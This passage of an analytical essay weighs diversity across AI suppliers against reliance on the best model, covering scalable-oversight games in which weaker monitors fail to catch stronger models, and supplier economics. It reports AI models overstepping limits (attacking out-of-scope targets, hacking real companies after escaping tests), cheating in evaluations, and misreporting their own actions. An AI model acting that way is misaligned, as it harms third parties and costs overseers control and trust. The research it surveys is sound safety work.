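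Splitting the work gives the unsound model half as many chances to act, but the reader suspects this is "a very small effect". Having a sound model watch the unsound one might matter more, but the reader isn't sure it would halve the risk. The reader still supports mixing, partly because a company can stop using a model when evidence against it builds up, a choice it wouldn't have if it ran only copies of one model.

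Another reader worries that schemers from different developers might have similar goals and work together. But according to the post, different models will probably find it harder to coordinate and may even expose each other. The calculation leaves this out, so if it is true, the estimate for the mixture is too pessimistic.

According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a group at the university argues in PNAS Nexus that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently powerful AI, so safety should come from many systems with different values that hold each other in check. In an experiment, the group gave models different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions but also hard to correct once they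 had gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views.

The experiment concerned opinions in a discussion, where other systems have time to answer. It supports the idea that one sound participant can stop a group from drifting towards an extreme, although a model that is easy to correct may also be easy to mislead. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same protection when one system can do harm before the others respond.

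### Finding software flaws before attackers do

A pool of weaker models can fail even when only one of them needs to succeed, because the task may be too hard for all of them. Suppose a company wants to find the security flaws in its software before criminals do. Using several models should help, since any one model's discovery is enough. But if only the most capable model can find a certain flaw, ten weaker models may all report that the software is safe.

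Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes such a gap. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same challenges on real software and hardware, with no flaws planted in advance. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

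A model can fail every time at an attack that a more capable one reliably completes. The UK's AISI built a well-defended imitation of a company network and told models to gain control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. A company that tested this network only with models like Sol would have concluded that it was secure.

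AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, that no security staff were responding to the attack, and that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. These conditions affect the gap between Astra and Sol less than they affect the success rate. But both this test and Irregular's measured attacks, and neither counted how many flaws a defender repaired in time.

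As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers could find 40 flaws in a program. One strong model finds 36 of them, and each of three weaker models finds 24. If the weaker models' discoveries were independent, together they would find about 37, slightly more than the strong model. If they mostly find the same easy flaws, they might find only 28 together, leaving 12 for the attackers, compared with 4 for the strong model. Adding the weaker models to the strong one could not reduce the number of flaws found, but it is worthwhile only if they find enough extra flaws to justify their cost.

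The best model also gives the defender a head start. Criminals can download open-weight models, so a company that uses one to search for security flaws has no advantage over them. These models lag four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking, so a company with access to a leading model has roughly that long to repair what it finds. AISI cautions that this lag can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The head start also disappears if an attacker gets access to a leading model.

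### Checking work that a weaker system can't follow

A weaker member may also fail as a checker because it doesn't understand the work it is checking. Research on solving this problem is called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an overseer loses by being weaker than the system it oversees. Language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop or catch the other, Houdini.

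| Game | What Houdini does | What the Guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among the players and eliminates them one by one | Five villagers discuss who it is and vote |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers to a question | A judge reads the debate and picks a side |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful function in a computer program | Inspects the program |
| Wargames | Plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company | Plays the monitor that tries to stop it |

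Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. The study then compared the ratings in each game with the models' general ability, as measured by their Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

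"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 Elo points ahead of the overseer in general ability. The estimates are 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code, 9.4 percent for Wargames and 51.7 percent for Debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. They fall further when the overseen system is even stronger.

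These numbers are estimates from lines fitted to the results, not direct observations. In the code game, even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half of their games against the weakest Guards, so the Guards did far better than the 10 percent estimate. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to misbehave, so the models were acting out an escape, which is very different from a real one.

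A 400-point gap is also large, since people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. Leading models from rival developers are probably much closer, so the result is a reason to avoid a far weaker overseer but is weak evidence about a rival that is a few weeks behind.

In three of the four games, general ability helped a model more as Guard than as Houdini. Backdoor Code was the exception, because more capable models more often produced a harmful function that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

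### What weaker overseers can still do

Weaker models can help if a buyer uses them in sequence to oversee stronger ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose overseeing is the easier job, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and suppose the target system is 800 points more capable than the trusted one. If the trusted system oversees the target directly, it succeeds about 9 percent of the time. If oversight is split into four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds about 76 percent of the time, and all four succeed about 33 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that without the Guard's initial advantage, a single step is best,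 though in this example it would succeed only 1 percent of the time.

A company that can't build such a ladder has to choose between a checker that understands the work and one that makes different mistakes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a second copy of the strong model can follow 90 percent of the work but shares 80 percent of the first copy's faults. If these two things are unrelated, it catches 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent, of the faults. A weaker rival that shares only half of the faults catches more than that if it can follow over 36 percent of the work. A weaker checker can therefore be better, but only if it can follow enough of the work. A reader of *The Case for Mixed Deployment* similarly argues that if one developer's model is much smarter than all the others, a copy of it may be a better monitor than a rival.

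A checker can also be weak in general but good at one thing. According to *Confirmation bias*, many researchers have found that feedback from small, specialised checking models can improve some aspect of a strong model's work. A small model trained to check drug doses might be more useful to a hospital than a larger general-purpose model.

### The most capable system may not be the safest

In the examples so far, the strong system has also been the least likely to be faulty. In September 2026, OpenAI found an exception in its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October but shelved after internal tests. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.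 It also reported its own actions less reliably.

The two changes may be connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. A model that is less likely to stop at an obstacle may also be less likely to stop when that obstacle is a rule. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance is hard to find.

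In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but its safety had not improved to match. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model's results on most alignment tests as similar to GPT-6 Astra's and adds that it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

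AISI had already found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older models to attack targets outside its assigned task. In a simulated security exercise, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which targets were allowed.

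Some of the difference may come from skill, because the percentages count only completed attacks and leave out attempts that failed. For harms that one system can cause alone, though, it hardly matters to the victim whether a model failed or never tried. A more capable model can do more damage with the same bad judgement.

These rates show what a mixed pool does to such a risk. Suppose a company gives the task to all three models once each, and their behaviour is independent. The chance of at least one completed attack is

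1 − (1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.063) ≈ 0.34,

which is higher than for Astra alone. If the company gives the task to one of the three at random, the chance is about 12 percent. If it uses only GPT-5.5, the observed rate is zero, although that doesn't prove the model would never do it. The safest choice here is a single system, but it is the least capable of the three.

AISI ran these tests with the safeguards meant to block such attacks switched off, and the models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In more than 54,000 simulated tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many of the more serious warnings for Astra as for Sol.

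Both findings can be true, because Astra may break rules less often in ordinary work and still go further in the kind of situation AISI designed. OpenAI's average matters more to a company that uses the model for office work, and AISI's result matters more to one that uses it for security testing. But Astra may have recognised OpenAI's tests as tests, so neither result establishes how it behaves in real use.

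### Safety doesn't follow the capability ranking

Older tests show no simple relationship between capability and good behaviour. In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models cheat in security tests by using shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
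|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating. Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models in the group, cheated least. The oldest OpenAI model cheated more than its two successors, but the newest cheated slightly more than the one before it. A buyer therefore can't assume that the best model is the safest, or that an older one is safer.

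All five models cheated at least sometimes, so mixing them would not have eliminated cheating. Sometimes a model admitted what it had done but described it as allowed, possibly because it had misunderstood the rules.

When models do differ, one of them can account for most of the harm. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. One model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and a second model took the other two. OpenAI says the second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

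The five models that caused no trouble didn't prevent the trouble that the other two caused. AISI wasn't using the models to check one another, so this isn't evidence against pools whose models do. But it suggests that when one faulty model is enough to cause harm, a buyer gains more by removing the worst model than by adding good ones. Finding the worst model requires testing all of them for the particular harm, since a ranking by capability won't identify it.

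### Four developers with the same tester

Models from different developers can also share a risk unrelated to how they were built. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes this to a setup mistake by Google's outside testing partner and reports that Gemini stopped each time. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents with the same partner. In Anthropic's case, the mistake left the test environment connected to the open internet, and Claude models got into the systems of three organisations.

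The partner was Irregular, the company that compared Astra with Sol. Irregular describes the incidents at all four developers as one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). It told the developers in late July, but they informed the public separately, and Google did so last. A company that had bought one model from each developer would have had four suppliers that shared one tester, and the published accounts of the incidents would not have revealed this until Google came forward.

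Hiring four testers would not necessarily have made such accidents rarer. Suppose each tester has a 5 percent chance of making this mistake in a given year. If all four developers use the same tester, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them have an incident. If each uses a different tester, there is an 18.5 percent chance that at least one has an incident, and almost no chance that all four do. The average number of developers affected is the same. Once a shared tester finds the mistake, it can also correct it for everyone.

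Separate testers are more useful for finding dangerous behaviour in a model, because one tester that notices the behaviour can be enough to stop a release.

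## Who pays for diversity, and what does competition do to their willingness?

A firm that gives up the best AI system for the sake of diversity bears the loss itself, while most of the protection goes to other people. Outages and price rises give a firm some reason to keep a second supplier, but it has little reason to care how many other firms use the same model. Suppose a hospital switches from the model every other hospital in its region uses to the second-best one. Its discharge letters are then slightly worse every day. If the popular model fails, the region still has one hospital working normally, which helps patients across the region a great deal but does very little for that hospital's budget.

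### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm can lower the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by moving some of its work from the best AI system to a weaker but different one. On average, that prevents $1 billion in losses. The change costs the firm $200 million directly and another $600 million in lost profit, because customers leave for rivals that still use the best system for everything. The firm would bear only 5 percent of the catastrophe's losses, perhaps because it is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that, so its share of the average benefit is $50 million.

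| In millions of dollars | Firm acting alone | Firm, if a rule binds all rivals | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | +50 | +50 | +1,000 |
| Direct cost | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Customers lost to rivals | −600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −750 | −150 | +800 |

The last column leaves out the lost customers because rivals gain roughly what the firm loses, which economists call a transfer. The transfer is imperfect because customers spend time and money on switching. Some also leave because the weaker system serves them worse, and they would still be served worse if a rule made every firm use weaker systems. But even if the whole $600 million were a real cost to society, the total would be $800 million, still less than the $1 billion benefit. If the customers moved to a rival that takes greater risks, however, that would cancel some of the protection.

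A rule that binds all rivals stops customers from leaving for a firm that has skipped the expense. The firm would still lose $150 million by making the change, so it wouldn't make the change if it could avoid the rule. To offset that loss, a government could pay the firm a subsidy of at least $150 million or make it liable for at least 20 percent of the damage. Liability for 20 percent would raise the firm's own benefit from the change to $200 million. Without a rule for its rivals, the subsidy would have to be at least $750 million or the liability at least 80 percent.

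Liability is also limited by what a firm can pay. A firm worth $50 billion can't pay $200 billion, which is 20 percent of the damage. Making it liable for more than it owns doesn't change its calculation unless the law also requires it to buy insurance.

A firm may want a rule requiring every firm to make a change that it wouldn't make alone. Suppose five identical firms all make the change, and each lowers the probability of catastrophe by another 0.1 percentage points. Each firm gains $50 million from its own change and $200 million from the other four, and pays $200 million, so it comes out $50 million ahead. But each would do better if the other four made the change and it didn't, because it would save $200 million and give up only $50 million. This is a collective action problem, and it explains how a company can sincerely ask for regulation while declining to act first.

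The example also assumes that somebody knows how much the risk falls. Society gains if the change lowers the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, but nobody can measure a change that small in the probability of something that has never happened. A government that imposed the cost would have to rely on judgement, and the firms could always argue that the benefit was imaginary.

### What developers do when safety costs them their position

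AI developers face this problem when they pay for safety of any kind. Anthropic had committed to pausing development of a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this had not yet happened.

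Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and that promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic will then match them before it continues. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at comparable cost, but not necessarily to delay a model to do so. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and kept the appendix on competitors.

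It is hard to say how much of the change was due to competition. Anthropic told Business Insider that it reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. But in its announcement Anthropic (2026) also blames its own thresholds, which were so ambiguous that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. It also reports that it put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It no longer promises the much stricter safeguards for future models, and some of those safeguards may be impossible for any company to achieve without government help.

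The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They say Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but now starts with looser ones and tightens them if others are strict or if it is well ahead. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

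Developers have nonetheless accepted some costly delays. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, because a model that oversteps users' limits could have driven customers away.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and describes the company's voluntary steps. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted the decision.

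Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's point that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. On Epoch AI's index, the typical leading model has kept its place for about seven weeks, so a developer that delays a release by six weeks could lose most of the time its model would have led.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for delaying its next model. Its shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, the rise was worth roughly $90 billion. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated that weekend, and some investors may have read the delay as a sign that the next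 model was unusually powerful.

Amodei's explanation is that restraint brings commercial benefits. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is a chief executive describing his own company, but if he is right about recruitment, a developer's private benefit from safety is larger than its share of the damage it avoids, and the 5 percent in the example is too low for companies like his.

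The waiting periods in Amodei's plan give a rough idea of how much more a developer would do if its rivals had to do the same. He proposes that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, less than a quarter as long. Fudan University similarly describes Anthropic's proposed full pause as conditional and collective. Leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, and someone would have to verify that they had.

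These points concern paying for safety in general, and it is probably harder to persuade companies to pay for diversity. When a developer delays a model, newspapers report it, and recruits and investors can respond. Hardly anyone notices when an insurance company chooses the second-best model because its competitors all use the best one. Developers also have little reason to promote diversity among their customers, since it means sending some of them to a rival.

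### A simulation of a firm that spreads its AI

Spreading work across suppliers can also protect the firm that does it. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, an essay entered for a student prize at Cambridge in March, simulates a firm whose employees increasingly rely on the same AI. If the firm makes n decisions, each wrong with probability p, and the average correlation between errors is ρ, the variance of the number of wrong decisions is

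np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A firm that makes 200 decisions, each with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, will make 40 mistakes on average, whatever the correlation between its errors. If the errors are independent, the total typically differs from 40 by about 6, but a correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about 26. Correlated errors therefore make the firm's bad quarters far worse without changing its average results.

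The firm in Hatmi's model has 200 employees with a wide range of skills and ways of thinking. In 92 percent of quarters, conditions are stable and the AI is reliable on most tasks. In the other 8 percent, an outside shock hits the firm and the AI becomes unreliable on more tasks at the same time. Hatmi took the 8 percent from the rate at which large IT projects fail catastrophically. He links the errors through one shared factor, as bank regulators do when they model loan defaults.

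When this firm adopts AI without precautions, its average errors fall by 38 percent compared with using no AI, but its worst-case quarterly loss (the loss it exceeds in only 1 percent of quarters) rises by 56 percent. Hatmi then lowers a parameter for the concentration of the firm's AI systems from 0.90, close to a monoculture, to 0.30. This cuts the worst-case loss by about 15 percent, though the essay also gives the reduction as 13.5 percent.

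The size of the cut depends heavily on that parameter. Hatmi assumes that a firm can reach 0.30 by using different models for strategic decisions, routine processing and quality checks. But he didn't run any actual models, and models on the market share many of their mistakes even when they come from different developers. He does warn that contracts with several vendors achieve nothing if all the work still goes through one central process. He gives no figure for what the firm loses by using weaker models in some of these roles.

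Other precautions did more than using several vendors in the same simulation. Flagging doubtful AI answers to employees cut the worst case by 19.2 percent. Making employees record their own judgement before consulting the AI cut it by 36 percent, though output fell from 1.25 to 1.10 times its level without AI. Using several vendors is attractive because a purchasing department could arrange it within weeks, while making employees record their judgement first takes months of reorganisation.

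Hatmi claims that no firm has an incentive to adopt any of these measures without regulation. He bases this on the argument that firms bear very different shares of their own worst-case losses, which the simulation doesn't test. The first two columns of figures below are his. The last assumes that spreading work across vendors cuts the whole worst-case loss by 15 percent.

| Type of firm | Share of the loss it bears | Worst-case loss from its point of view | What spreading vendors saves it |
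|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-up | 10% | 171 | 26 |
| Mid-sized firm | 60% | 1,029 | 154 |
| Large corporation | 100% | 1,714 | 257 |

A start-up that collapses leaves most of the damage to its clients and investors, and it may well fail within five years anyway, so it ignores the risk of relying on the single best AI system and takes the extra output. Established firms then feel pressure to do the same. This last step is weak, because a large corporation that bears its whole loss has a good reason to spread its AI across vendors. It would decide against this only if diversifying cost it more in lost business than it saved in bad quarters. Hatmi's figures support the narrower claim that firms able to leave their losses to others will underinvest in diversity, and that competition may push some other firms to do so too.

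### How concentrated the suppliers are

Hatmi reports that three providers receive 88 percent of what companies spend on AI. He cites Menlo Ventures, an investment company that owns part of Anthropic and publishes market surveys. Menlo Ventures (2025) puts 2025 spending on generative AI at $37 billion, more than three times the 2024 figure.

Its mid-year survey, reported in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. Anthropic had 32 percent of business use, OpenAI 25 percent, Google 20 percent, Meta 9 percent and DeepSeek 1 percent, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). The top three together had 77 percent. The later figure of 88 percent measures spending, so the two may not be comparable.

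These shares allow a rough estimate of how often two firms depend on the same developer. If each firm picks one developer at random in proportion to the shares, the chance that two firms pick the same one is the sum of the squared shares. For mid-2025 it was 21 to 23 percent, depending on how the remaining 13 percent of the market divides. At the end of 2023, when OpenAI had half the market and Anthropic had 12 percent, it was at least 26 percent. Competition between developers made the market somewhat more diverse in those 18 months, although no customer had to pay for diversity itself. If three developers now share 88 percent, the chance is again at least 26 percent.

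The estimates are shaky. Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in one of the companies it ranks, and 150 people are a small sample of a large market. The size of the market is also disputed. According to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, four widely cited revenue figures from 2025 differ by a factor of 40, partly because they count different things.

Market shares also don't show how many suppliers each firm uses. If three developers each have a third of the market, every firm might split its work among all three, or each firm might rely on just one. Splitting the work protects a firm against losing a supplier. If each firm relies on one developer, a single developer's failure stops a third of the firms completely and doesn't affect the rest. A regulator who wanted more diversity would need to know which arrangement firms were using.

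Customers' reasons for changing models suggest that few are trying to spread their risk. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes, companies moving to a new model most often mentioned security and safety (46 percent), then price (44 percent), performance (42 percent) and expanded capabilities (41 percent). Most of those that mentioned safety presumably meant the safety of their own data and products. The survey also found that some companies left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. By mid-2025, Tully and colleagues saw spending consolidate around a few high-performing models. If all customers switch to the leading model, they still end up relying on the same one.

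### Who has made others pay

Governments have forced some industries to pay for diversity. A 1984 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule requires pressurised-water reactors to have backup equipment that differs from the normal shutdown system. If the reactor fails to shut down when it should, this equipment stops the turbine and starts the auxiliary supply of cooling water. Every such reactor has to comply, so no operator can undercut another by leaving the equipment out. The regulator also licenses each plant and can check that the two systems are different.

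Aviation regulators have been less strict about how software is designed. Airbus and Boeing made opposite choices about whether to use several different versions of the same software, and both got their aircraft certified. A regulator that sets a required level of safety and lets the manufacturer choose the method avoids forcing diversity on a company that has a better use for the money. This works only if someone can check that the required level has been met, which is difficult for rare failures and even harder for failures that would affect many companies at once.

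Bank regulators limit concentration directly. Under the international Basel standards, a bank's exposure to a single borrower or group of connected borrowers generally can't exceed 25 percent of its core capital. Hatmi suggests similar limits on dependence on one AI provider. But dependence on a model is much harder to measure than a loan, which has a dollar value. A firm might send only 5 percent of its queries to one developer and still be unable to operate without those queries.

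Financial rules have so far set no limit on how much a firm can depend on one technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to consider whether a contract for an important digital service would make them too dependent on one provider, and to have a plan for leaving that provider. The act should cover AI bought as an online service, so it is probably the closest that any law in force comes to requiring diversity. But it doesn't require a bank to use two suppliers, and a bank that has considered the risk carefully can still choose the same model as every other bank. Hatmi notes that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, has named uniform models and reliance on a few providers as weaknesses.

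A government can also pay for diversity directly, as a customer. In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, with contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. When Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA brought it back empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following year. Hiring only SpaceX would have saved most of the money, but NASA couldn't have known in 2014 which company would succeed.

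Public purchasing is a suitable way to diversify AI because a government bears much more of the loss from a national catastrophe than any firm does. In the worked example, a buyer that bore 20 percent of the loss would break even on the direct cost. A government also has no customers to lose to a rival. It could require ministries or public hospitals that do the same work to use different developers' models. Some hospitals would then have to accept a weaker model than others, and they would reasonably expect compensation.

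Laws written specifically for AI do none of this. Hatmi points out that the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of individual decisions and doesn't address what happens when thousands of organisations rely on the same model. Anthropic describes the rules in California, New York and the European code of practice for AI developers as requirements to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Those duties apply to each developer separately, so a developer could meet them all while supplying every hospital in the country. Amodei's proposed law wouldn't change that, because its five principles are risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

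A law that slowed the leading AI developer more than those behind it could still reduce what customers give up for diversity, because the second-best system would be closer in capability to the best. The gap would stay the same if the law slowed all developers equally.

A legal duty to diversify would also need enforcement. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited every year, and Hatmi cites a study in which only 4.6 percent of organisations complied. An inspector can ask to see an audit report, but enforcing a diversity rule would require finding out whether two models make different mistakes. If the rule only counted suppliers, a firm could comply by signing a contract with a second supplier and sending it almost no work.
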